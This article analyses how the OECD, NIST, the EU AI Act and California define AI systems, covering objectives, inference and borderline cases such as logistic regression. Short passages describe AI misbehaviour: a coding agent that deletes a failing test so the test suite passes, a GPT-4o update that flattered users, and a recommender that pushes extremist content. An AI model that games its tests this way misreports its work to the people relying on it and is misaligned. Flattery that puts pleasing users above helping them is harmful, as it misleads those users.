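# How Laws and Standards Define AI Systems That Infer How to Act on Physical or Virtual Environments

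## The main definitions and where their wording comes from

A legal definition of artificial intelligence determines which computer systems an AI law or standard applies to. Many current definitions are based on one sentence by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted the first version in May 2019 and rewrote it in November 2023. The current version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs, which can influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law of 2024, repeats the core of that sentence word for word. A California statute of the same year, Assembly Bill (AB) 2885, uses similar wording. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards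 and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, differs more. NIST published it in January 2023, before the OECD's rewrite, and it does not include the words "infers" or "implicit".

All of these texts describe an AI system by the outputs it produces, and none requires the system to act, even though "influence physical or virtual environments" sounds like a description of acting. A chatbot that only answers questions is an AI system just as much as a program that books and pays for flights. The paraphrase "systems that infer how to act" goes further than any of the texts. No enacted or proposed law appears to use that phrase, though a few come close.

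### What a legal definition has to do

Computer scientists have never agreed on what AI is, but their research has continued anyway. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) repeats a remark by the researcher Oliviero Stock that a hundred AI researchers would give a hundred definitions. Legislators have less room for such disagreement, since a company's duties can depend on whether its product counts as AI. Trincado Castán suggests that they could adopt computer scientists' meaning of the word, write a broad definition that covers many kinds of software, write separate definitions for separate settings, or regulate uses and outputs directly without defining AI.

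The OECD avoided part of the difficulty by defining an "AI system" rather than "AI". *What is AI?*, the OECD's explainer on the definition, calls a system "more tangible and actionable", but also says that no clear line separates AI from other software. Its example is optical character recognition, which converts scanned pages into text. The public once considered this AI and mostly no longer does, although it still uses textbook AI methods.

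Drafters also have to choose whether to define AI by its techniques or by what it does. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, started with techniques. Its original proposal for the AI Act, which the Council of Europe quotes, covered software developed with methods listed in an appendix. According to Trincado Castán, the problem with such a list is that AI researchers have no agreed classification of techniques to base it on.

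California took the opposite approach, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a pending bill, explains why. Developers keep changing how they build their systems, so a definition lasts longer if it describes behaviour rather than inner workings. The analysis adds that businesses and courts should be able to tell whether a law covers a product without first settling technical questions about its design. The committee also prefers to start with a broad definition, because legislators can narrow it for one statute more easily than they can stretch a narrow one to cover new systems. California's definition took effect on 1 January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 code sections.

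A company's obligations depend on more than whether it falls under the definition. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, points out that other terms in the same law, such as "developer", "deployer" or "high-risk system", often matter just as much. It also gives a reason for American drafters to take more care over single words than they used to. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency now has less power to fix a loose definition afterwards.

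### The agent in the textbooks

The OECD's formula has an older relative in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treat AI as the study of agents. An agent, for them, is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through actuators. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A software agent receives keystrokes, files and network messages, and it acts by writing files, sending messages or putting something on a screen. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour as a function

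$$f: P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of all possible histories of percepts (whatever the sensors have delivered so far) and $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent. Give the function a history and it returns the next thing to do.

The OECD has said that it built its 2019 definition on this picture, which is where the word "environments" comes from. The definition does not mention sensors or any kind of input, and it replaces the textbook's actions with "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The OECD's system therefore stops one step earlier than the textbook's agent. It produces an output, which changes the environment only if a person or another machine does something with it.

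How much this matters depends on what counts as an action. If displaying text is enough, a chatbot meets the textbook's definition as easily as the OECD's. Another textbook chapter, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines an agent just as broadly, as "something that acts in an environment", and its examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. In that chapter, only an agent's actions count in judging it, so two agents with the same effect on the world are equally good. The legal definitions contain no such rule. A thermostat acts on a room, but it is debatable whether it *infers* anything. An image classifier clearly produces outputs, but it may never affect anything outside itself.

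### The five texts side by side

The table gives the operative words of each definition. The two OECD wordings come from the OECD explainer, and the third column comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The wording of Article 3(1) of the AI Act comes from a quotation by Holistic AI, a compliance company, and the wording of AB 2885 comes from a quotation by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

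| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | NIST 2023 | EU AI Act 2024 | California 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
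| Input and inference | none | "infers, from the input it receives, how to" | none | "infers, from the input it receives, how to" | "infer from the input it receives how to" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs", with no examples |
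| Effect on surroundings | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |
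| Adaptiveness | none | "adaptiveness after deployment" | none | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | none |

The texts fall into two generations. NIST's belongs with the OECD's of 2019, and the EU's and California's belong with the OECD's of 2023.

NIST cites two sources in a note, the OECD's 2019 recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology. The word "engineered" isn't in the OECD's definition, so it must have come from the standard or from NIST's own drafters. NIST also dropped "human-defined" from the description of objectives, ten months before the OECD did. NIST put nothing in its place, so its definition doesn't specify whether a system's objectives can be implicit.

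NIST's shorter definition leaves out "infers", which is a little odd because Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and that act's own definition of AI includes inference. Adams and colleagues also trace the act's definition to the OECD. Its first sentence is nearly the same as the OECD's 2019 definition. Its second, in Saint Louis University's copy, describes systems that perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models, and then "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". The omission probably has little practical effect, because nobody has a legal duty to follow the framework.

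### What the OECD changed in 2023

When the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, it told one of its committees to report on them within five years. After work on that report had begun, member countries decided to revise the definition of an AI system first. The OECD gives two reasons for the revision. It wanted to keep the definition technically accurate after the arrival of generative AI, and it wanted consistent wording across its definition and the AI rules that the EU and Japan were developing.

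The largest change was to the wording on objectives, where "explicit or implicit" replaced "human-defined", because a developer may write an objective directly into a system or let it emerge from rules or training. The OECD's examples of implicit objectives are a self-driving car that follows traffic rules with no stated aim of protecting lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text.

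The phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to" was also new. The OECD said it added the phrase to underline the role of input, which can be rules or data and can come from people or machines. That purpose is more modest than requiring some kind of reasoning, which is how a reader might take "infers". The 2019 definition had not mentioned input, which an agent would receive through its sensors.

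The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the principles apply to systems that generate text, images or video. It described content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. On that view, ChatGPT was already an AI system under the 2019 wording.

The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" suggests that virtual environments are unreal. The OECD rejects that suggestion, since virtual environments accept "real actions from the AI system" and send real sensory inputs back to it. Its explanation of the definition again uses the language of sensors and actuators, which does not appear in the definition itself.

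The last changes were to the sentence on autonomy. The OECD added adaptiveness to cover systems that keep changing during use, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. It also replaced "operate with varying levels of autonomy" because the phrase could be read as saying that a single system's autonomy varies over time, when the intended meaning was that some systems have more autonomy than others.

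The position of the word "can" also changed, without explanation. In the 2019 wording, a system "can" make predictions that influence environments. Since 2023, the outputs need only be able to influence them. Read literally, the newer wording more easily covers a forecast that is stored in a log file and never read.

The OECD (2024) says its members approved the revision in November 2023, and it followed up with an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. Adams and colleagues instead date the update to 2024, and a footnote in the California committee's analysis dates it to July 2023.

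### How the EU and California took it over

The EU had already moved away from its list of techniques by the time the OECD finished its new definition. Trincado Castán describes a debate in which the EU's institutions proposed different definitions, and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD's new text was likely to end up in the Act. The Act's final definition is identical to the OECD's from "explicit or implicit objectives" to "virtual environments".

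The EU and the OECD probably borrowed wording from each other. The Commission's original proposal already had the phrase "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" when the OECD's definition had neither "outputs" nor "content". The OECD said it wanted to align with the EU, so it is plausible that it took these words from the proposal and that the EU later took them back from the OECD. However, the OECD does not say where it found them.

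The EU kept the OECD's older wording on autonomy in the Act, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped as ambiguous. The EU also moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main definition. The OECD mentions them in a second sentence, as a general remark about how AI systems differ, whereas the EU makes them part of the description that each system has to meet. Holistic AI suggests that the mention of adaptiveness could therefore limit the Act to systems that keep learning, and exclude static ones that their developers update from time to time. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "may", because a system that *may* exhibit adaptiveness still fits the description if it never does.

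California's legislature adapted the OECD's 2023 text and, according to the committee, took "engineered or machine-based" from NIST. It is not obvious what "engineered" adds. Because of the "or", a system could qualify without being machine-based, and a computer grown from living cells might be an example. The legislature left out adaptiveness and the examples of outputs. Omitting the examples probably changes little, since the OECD's text introduced them with "such as". California's definition also describes a single system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which fits the OECD's unintended reading better than the intended one. Taken literally, this wording excludes a system with a constant level of autonomy, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

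### Near misses for "infer how to act"

The closest wording in a proposed law is in a 2023 Brazilian draft bill. In the unofficial translation in the collection *International definitions of AI*, the bill covers computer systems "designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives". Achieving an objective usually takes action, so this is closer to describing an agent than the OECD's formula is. But the bill specifies that the system achieves its objectives through predictions, recommendations or decisions that may influence the environment.

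Among enacted laws, the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 comes closest to describing AI as a system that infers how to act. Under its definition, the system works out "options for information or action" but does not have to carry them out.

The American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the source of the first definition of AI to come before Congress, includes acting but does not mention inference. It gives five alternative descriptions of AI, the fifth of which covers an "intelligent software agent or embodied robot that achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting, among other things. This description puts Russell and Norvig's concept of an agent into federal law, a year before the OECD adopted its principles. Adams and colleagues treat the act's definition as the first in a separate family, and later American drafters have mostly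 adopted it by reference and without change. In the OECD's family, the concept of an agent has reappeared only recently, as a separately defined term. In July 2026, for example, the California committee considered a definition of "agentic AI" alongside the general one.

### NIST's revision and the change of name

NIST states on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that version 1.0 "is being revised" but gives no date for the new version. The only changes that NIST has described are political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects the definition. NIST does not appear to have released a revised text by early December 2026, so the January 2023 wording still stands.

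On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". In AI research, "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order's term is much wider. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it covers whatever counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which is the definition from the 2020 act.

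NIST (2026) has already switched to "SI", and on 9 November it announced a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems" in a bulletin. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. The privacy lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the federal order leaves statutes unchanged because it applies only to official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. That period ended on 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public.

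Until one does, the order's definition is the obvious candidate for any federal document that needs one, including NIST's revised framework. Adopting it would move NIST's definition further from those of the OECD, the EU and California. The 2020 act still uses the OECD's 2019 wording, including the requirement that a system's objectives be "human-defined". NIST left that requirement out in 2023, and the OECD deleted it later that year.

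## Explicit and implicit objectives

The OECD's current definition, like those of the EU and California, covers systems with implicit objectives as well as explicit ones. The OECD's 2024 memorandum sorts objectives into four kinds, and one system can have several kinds at once.

### The OECD's four kinds

An objective is explicit and human-defined, in the OECD's terms, when a developer encodes it directly into the system. It usually takes the form of a mathematical function whose value the system, or the process that trains it, tries to raise or lower. A spam filter is a simple case, and it is among the examples in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the AI Act's definition. The filter learns from emails that people have labelled. Write $y_i = 1$ if email $i$ is spam and $y_i = 0$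 if it isn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability of spam that the filter assigns to it. A standard loss function, meaning a score for how wrong the filter is, would be

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Training adjusts the filter to make $L$ smaller. A spam email adds about 0.11 to the sum if the filter gives it a 0.9 probability of being spam, and about 2.3 if the filter gives it 0.1.

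In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from feedback, the explicit objective is usually a cumulative reward:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a developer trains a robot arm to pick things up, with a reward of 1 for a successful grasp, 0 for anything else, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A grasp at step 5 is worth 0.59 and a grasp at step 20 only 0.12, so training favours speed. An arm that crushes the object as it grasps it still earns the full reward, unless the developer subtracts something for damage.

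An objective can also be implicit in rules, as in the OECD's example of a self-driving car with a rule to stop at red lights. The system doesn't contain a statement of the rule's purpose, but the person who wrote the rule knew it, so an implicit objective can be intentional.

Large language models have objectives that are implicit in their training data. The OECD's categories overlap most here, because such a model also has an explicit objective, to predict the next word, with a loss function much like the spam filter's. The model picks up a different objective, which the OECD calls the "ultimate objective", by imitating people's writing. The OECD accepts that the engineers may not know what objectives their data contains.

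The last kind of objective is one that is not fully known in advance. Some recommender systems start without fully knowing what a user wants and narrow it down from the user's feedback. This category differs somewhat from the others because it concerns how much anyone knows at the start, and the general aim of pleasing the user could still be explicit.

Explicit mathematical objectives often apply only in the build phase. A finished spam filter, for example, no longer calculates its loss when it sorts an email. The Commission's approach allows for this, because an element of the definition can be present in only the build phase or only the use phase.

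### Deducing an objective from behaviour

The European Commission, too, defines an explicit objective as a clearly stated goal that the developer encodes in the system. It defines an implicit objective as a goal that may be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Such a goal may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The OECD's categories mostly concern where an objective came from, and the Commission adds a way to identify implicit ones.

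Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one objective. A car that stops at every red light could be obeying the law or avoiding accidents. To tell which, an observer would need to see it in a situation where the two objectives require different actions, such as an empty junction with an ambulance waiting behind the car. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal pursuit for this kind of problem. The ambiguity probably matters little for the AI Act's definition, because a system only has to have some objective, and nobody has to establish which one.

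### Objective and intended purpose

The AI Act separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider, the company responsible for the system, has in mind for it. The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant whose internal objectives are to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. That purpose can bring conditions such as a required document format or a limit on the subjects users may ask about. Whether the assistant fulfils its purpose also depends on things outside the system, including the instructions for use and how the company fits the assistant into its customer service.

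An assistant could therefore meet its objectives but fail to serve its intended purpose, for example by answering accurately from an expenses policy that the company replaced last year. The provider decides on the intended purpose, and many duties under the Act depend on that decision, whereas a system can acquire an objective that nobody chose.

A single purpose is also hard to identify for general models. UC Berkeley researchers' *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) advised NIST to write "purposes" and "uses" in the plural. It argued that focusing on one intended use of a model like GPT-3, an early large language model, would miss many of its benefits and risks. GPT-3's training objective, next-word prediction, is the same whatever the use.

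### NIST's "given set of objectives"

It isn't obvious whether NIST's phrase "a given set of objectives" covers goals that nobody set. On a narrow reading, "given" means that somebody gave the system its objectives, so a goal that a model learned from its training data doesn't count. On a broad reading, "given" means "particular", as in "for a given value of $x$", so it doesn't matter where the objectives came from.

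The drafting history favours the broad reading. NIST's second draft, of August 2022, still said "a given set of human-defined objectives", but the final text, published five months later, omits "human-defined". Drafters who delete a restriction normally mean to lift it. However, NIST does not seem to have explained the deletion, and it may have thought "human-defined" redundant after "given".

NIST's later usage also supports the broad reading. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes, among the risks of AI agents, models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. NIST now applies the word "objective" even to goals that no one wanted the system to have. This is weak evidence of what the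 drafters meant three years earlier, but the broad reading still seems better.

The choice between the two readings will rarely affect whether NIST's definition covers a system. The narrow reading excludes a system only if nobody gave it an objective, and even a language model with many unintended goals has the objective its developers wrote, which is to predict the next word.

### Whether objectives always trace back to a person

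The OECD says the setting of a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who began the system's development, even when the objectives are implicit. But it acknowledges that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. In its 2023 explanation of the revised wording, the OECD also cited a system that can learn new objectives as an example of a system with implicit objectives.

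These statements are compatible only if the claim about tracing is weak. Somebody started every AI project, so the causal chain always begins with a person, but that person may not have chosen a particular objective or even known about it. The agent systems that NIST describes can contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. When one agent writes a task for another, the second agent's immediate objective comes from a machine. Tracing it further back leads to the user, the developers and the many people whose writing went into the training data, and possibly none of them had that task in mind.

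The Aspen Institute's handbook contains conflicting views on whether a definition of AI should describe objectives as "human-defined". Christine Custis argues that the phrase may not fit AI agents. Custis's example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, in which AI models guide the training of another model according to principles that people wrote. Nathan Walker also considers the phrase out of date and would change the US act of 2020 to cover "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". By contrast, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes the OECD for deleting "human-defined" from its 2023 text. Mitchell argues that the deletion left out the developers and made AI sound like something that exists apart from human creation.

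Walker's wording would partly satisfy both sides. It is also close to the position the OECD can defend, that every objective originates with people, sometimes through several steps. The OECD's own definition does not depend on this point, because the OECD deliberately left liability out of it.

### One request to an AI agent

Mitchell illustrates sub-goals with a request for a sandwich. To fulfil it, a system has to get out the bread and cut it, although the person asked for neither. Software agents break up requests in the same way. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to make a project pass all its tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works. The agent's developer may also have instructed it to leave files outside the project alone, by putting that instruction in the scaffold, the software around the model.

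| Goal | Who sets it | Explicit or implicit | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave outside files alone | Developer, in the scaffold | Explicit | Yes |
| Do what users ask | Developer, through training | Implicit | Yes |
| Make all the tests pass | User, in the request | Unclear | Yes |
| Find and repair the faulty code | Agent, for itself | Implicit | Yes |
| Check how the program handles dates | Agent, for a sub-agent | Unclear | Yes |
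| Delete a test that keeps failing | Agent, for itself | Implicit | No |

A user's request to an agent is hard to classify as an explicit or implicit objective. The Commission calls an objective explicit only if the developer encodes it, and the OECD treats a user's prompt as input. The agent's objective could be the one it was trained to pursue, which is to do what users ask, with the request only supplying the details. Or the objective could have arisen from interaction, which would make it implicit even though the request is explicit in the ordinary sense. The same problem arises when an agent writes a task for a sub-agent. The classification doesn't affect whether the agent is an AI system, because both kinds of objective count.

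Deleting the failing test is specification gaming. Every remaining test passes, so the agent has done what the programmer literally asked. The goal behind the deletion and the goal of repairing the code are both implicit. They differ only in that the programmer would welcome the second and not the first, and the definitions do not make that distinction.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had chosen explicit rewards, but it had not intended the goal of pleasing users at the expense of helping them. People inferred that goal from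 the model's answers, much as in the Commission's test. "Goal" may be too strong a word for this tendency, but the Commission's wording doesn't require anything more deliberate.

In 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley told NIST that a system can meet its literal goals and still behave in harmful ways that nobody anticipated. For example, a social media recommender can learn to raise engagement by showing people extremist content. The researchers wanted NIST to tell organisations to ask, for each objective, what perverse behaviour it might encourage.

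### Whether every program has an implicit objective

If behaviour is enough to establish an objective, it is hard to think of a program without one. A calculator's implicit objective would be correct arithmetic. Mitchell, in the essays by Custis and colleagues, asks what an implicit objective is and guesses that it might be a goal that a system sets for itself in order to reach one that a person set. The OECD uses the term more broadly, to include the unstated reasons behind hand-written rules. Mitchell also objects that the definition as a whole covers conventional weather forecasting, which applies physics equations to sensor readings and produces predictions that influence what people wear.

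The usual reply is that the other elements of the definition narrow it, and the European Commission's guidelines support this. The Commission calls the ability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". It excludes database filters, sales dashboards and a forecast that simply uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's, but never because the software lacks an objective. A traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules has a clear objective, and the OECD lists game-playing systems among those with explicit ones. The Commission still gives such a program as an example of a system outside the definition. It also excludes some physics-based simulations that use machine learning to run faster, so Mitchell's weather model would presumably be outside the AI Act as well.

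The reply works for the EU, but it means that the objectives element excludes almost nothing. It also relies on the Commission's reading of "infers", which the EU's Court of Justice could reject. The OECD has no comparable list of exclusions. It describes its definition as inclusive and expects that those who apply it may need to add narrower criteria.

NIST's definition has no inference element, so it can't exclude simple software on that ground. The Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheet software, but under NIST's wording, a spreadsheet formula that projects next month's sales has an objective and produces a prediction, and nothing else in the definition clearly excludes it.

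## What it means to infer how to produce an output

Since nearly every program has an objective, the EU relies on the word "infers" to separate AI systems from ordinary software, but the AI Act doesn't define it. Statisticians use the word to mean drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, while machine-learning engineers use it to mean applying a trained model to new data (Poretschkin, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, 2026). In the engineers' sense, a spam filter infers each time it scores an email.

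Under the OECD, EU and California definitions, a system infers *how to generate* outputs. When an email filter scores one email, it only produces an output. It learns how to score emails earlier, during training.

### Two senses of inference

In its 2024 memorandum, the OECD acknowledges that "inference" usually means computing an output from an input, typically after deployment. But it says that "infer how to generate outputs" should also be read to cover the build phase, when a model is derived from data.

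Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, includes both senses of inference: "the process of obtaining the outputs" and a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission assigns the first sense mainly to the use phase and the second mainly to the build phase. It considers "infer how to" broader than the engineers' meaning and reads the phrase as referring to the build phase.

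The difference between the two senses matters for very simple programs. A program that converts cups to litres by multiplying by 0.24 obtains an output from an input, but it doesn't derive a model, because a programmer supplied the 0.24. A spam filter obtains an output and also derives a model. The recital joins the two senses with "and", which suggests that a system needs both, although the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

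The Commission also says its understanding does not contradict ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology. The standard defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". Under a note to the definition, a premise in AI can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature (a measurable property of the input, such as income) or raw data. Training a spam filter fits this definition, with the emails as premises and the model as the conclusion. Converting cups to litres arguably fits too, because the standard sets no minimum amount of reasoning.

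### Techniques that count as inference

Recital 12 names two families of techniques, and the Commission gives examples of each. The larger is machine learning. Some systems learn from examples that people have labelled, such as medical scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached. Others look for patterns in unlabelled data, such as software that drug companies use to group chemical compounds by similarity. A system can also make its own labels by hiding part of the data and predicting it, which is how language models learn to continue a text. The Commission also lists reinforcement learning and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

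The other family consists of logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's main example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Suppose one rule in such a system connects fever and a stiff neck with possible meningitis, and another recommends a spinal tap for possible meningitis. Given a patient with both symptoms, the program recommends a spinal tap, although no single rule connects those symptoms with that test. The Commission also includes "search and optimisation methods" and language software built on grammar rules.

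An expert system need not learn anything from data, which is hard to reconcile with another sentence of recital 12 that excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, sees a contradiction here, since people define an expert system's rules as well. One could resolve it by distinguishing rules that fix each output directly, as in a payroll program, from rules that a program combines to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. The EU's legislators may have intended something like this, but they didn't include it in the recital.

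### What the Commission leaves outside

The Commission accepts that four groups of systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but still fall outside the definition, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

| Group | Commission's reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | They do not go beyond "basic data processing" | Machine learning that speeds up physics simulations or allocates a satellite's bandwidth |
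| Basic data processing | They follow fixed human instructions, or only describe data | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, statistical tests on opinion polls |
| Classical heuristics | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data | A chess program that uses the minimax algorithm |
| Simple prediction | A basic statistical rule can match their performance | Predicting a share price from its historical average, or a support request's duration from the mean of past requests |

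The Commission excludes the satellite software even though it uses machine learning to predict network traffic and assigns power and bandwidth accordingly. It does so because the learning improves the system's efficiency and doesn't adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". On the Commission's account, then, learning from data is not enough to make software an AI system, and it isn't necessary either, because expert systems qualify without it.

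### A credit model in numbers

The most disputed exclusion concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have long used to estimate whether a borrower will default. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and knows whether each borrower had paid a bill late before applying. Of the 800 who had not, 40 defaulted, or 5%. Of the 200 who had, 50 defaulted, or 25%. The model estimates the probability of default as

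$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}$$

where $x$ is 1 for an applicant who has paid late and 0 for anyone else. Fitting the model means finding the values of $b$ and $w$ that minimise the loss on past loans, using the same loss function as the spam filter's. With these records,

$$b = \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.94, \qquad w = \ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} - b \approx 1.85$$

A new applicant has paid a bill late. For this person $b + w \approx -1.09$, so

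$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{1.09}} \approx 0.25$$

If the lender rejects everyone with a probability above 0.2, it rejects this applicant.

People chose the formula and the input, but the weights, including the 1.85, come from data, much as recital 12 describes. If 100 of the 200 late payers had defaulted, $w$ would have been 2.94 and the applicant's probability 0.5. With a single yes-or-no input, the model only reproduces the default rates in the records. A real credit model needs weights for several inputs at once, but it gets them from data in the same way.

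### Whether paragraph 42 excludes logistic regression

Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate long-established ways of optimising, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read strictly, this excludes only software that helps such methods run faster, though many readers take it to exclude logistic regression itself.

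The strict reading fits the grammar and the examples that follow, which are all about making another calculation more efficient. But Poretschkin finds this reading puzzling, because speeding up or approximating an optimisation method generally plays no role in regression models. Fitting a regression involves optimisation, since it minimises a loss, but so does fitting any other machine-learning model.

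The Commission makes the problem worse with its stated reason, which is that these models "have the capacity to infer" but do not transcend basic data processing. According to recital 12, the capacity to infer is what transcends basic data processing. Poretschkin and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, both point out this conflict.

ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression is covered whenever it contributes to decisions about people. The argument relies on paragraph 45 of the Commission's guidelines, which distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. An authority that uses logistic regression to assess eligibility for public assistance is adjusting a decision-making model, so in ICCL's view the exclusion does not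 apply. This is a fair reading of the distinction, though the Commission never says that every system whose decision-making model is adjusted is an AI system.

Data Protection Report expected an exclusion for regression to be "hugely impactful" because firms use regression for consumer credit and for underwriting life and health insurance. But the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, which is a reason to doubt the broad exclusion. Under that exclusion, legislators would have set strict rules for credit scoring and then exempted one of the most common ways of doing it.

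The drafting history is less helpful. According to Poretschkin, a compromise draft by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique in a recital. The final Act doesn't. The omission is probably weak evidence about regression in particular, because the legislators also stopped listing specific methods in favour of a technology-neutral definition. A lender could still argue that they rejected the idea that logistic regression is machine learning.

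ICCL also objects to two of the Commission's criteria. The first treats long-established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre, and it is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of early expert systems, which are decades old. The second excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. Taken literally, this would require a company to build a simpler system and compare its product with it to find out whether the law applies.

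ICCL and Data Protection Report criticised passages in the February 2025 version of the guidelines. The Commission kept those passages when it formally adopted the guidelines that July. On the text alone, the narrow reading of paragraph 42 seems better, but it would not be unreasonable for a bank to rely on the broad one.

### Two scorecards from the same data

Poretschkin tries to make the dispute more precise by grading systems according to how much of their behaviour comes from data.

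| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The weights in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression with automatic selection of inputs |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features themselves | Deep neural networks, including large language models |

Poretschkin considers level 0 outside the Act, levels 3 and 4 inside it, and levels 1 and 2 unclear. The scale applies only to systems that learn from data, so it doesn't determine whether the Act covers expert systems.

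To see how the scale works in practice, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic, such as income or past late payments, and adds them up. Poretschkin used logistic regression to set the points in both scorecards, but chose the characteristics and divided them into bands differently for each.

For the first scorecard, an algorithm did both jobs. It divided each characteristic at the point that most reduced the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how uncertain they are:

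$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

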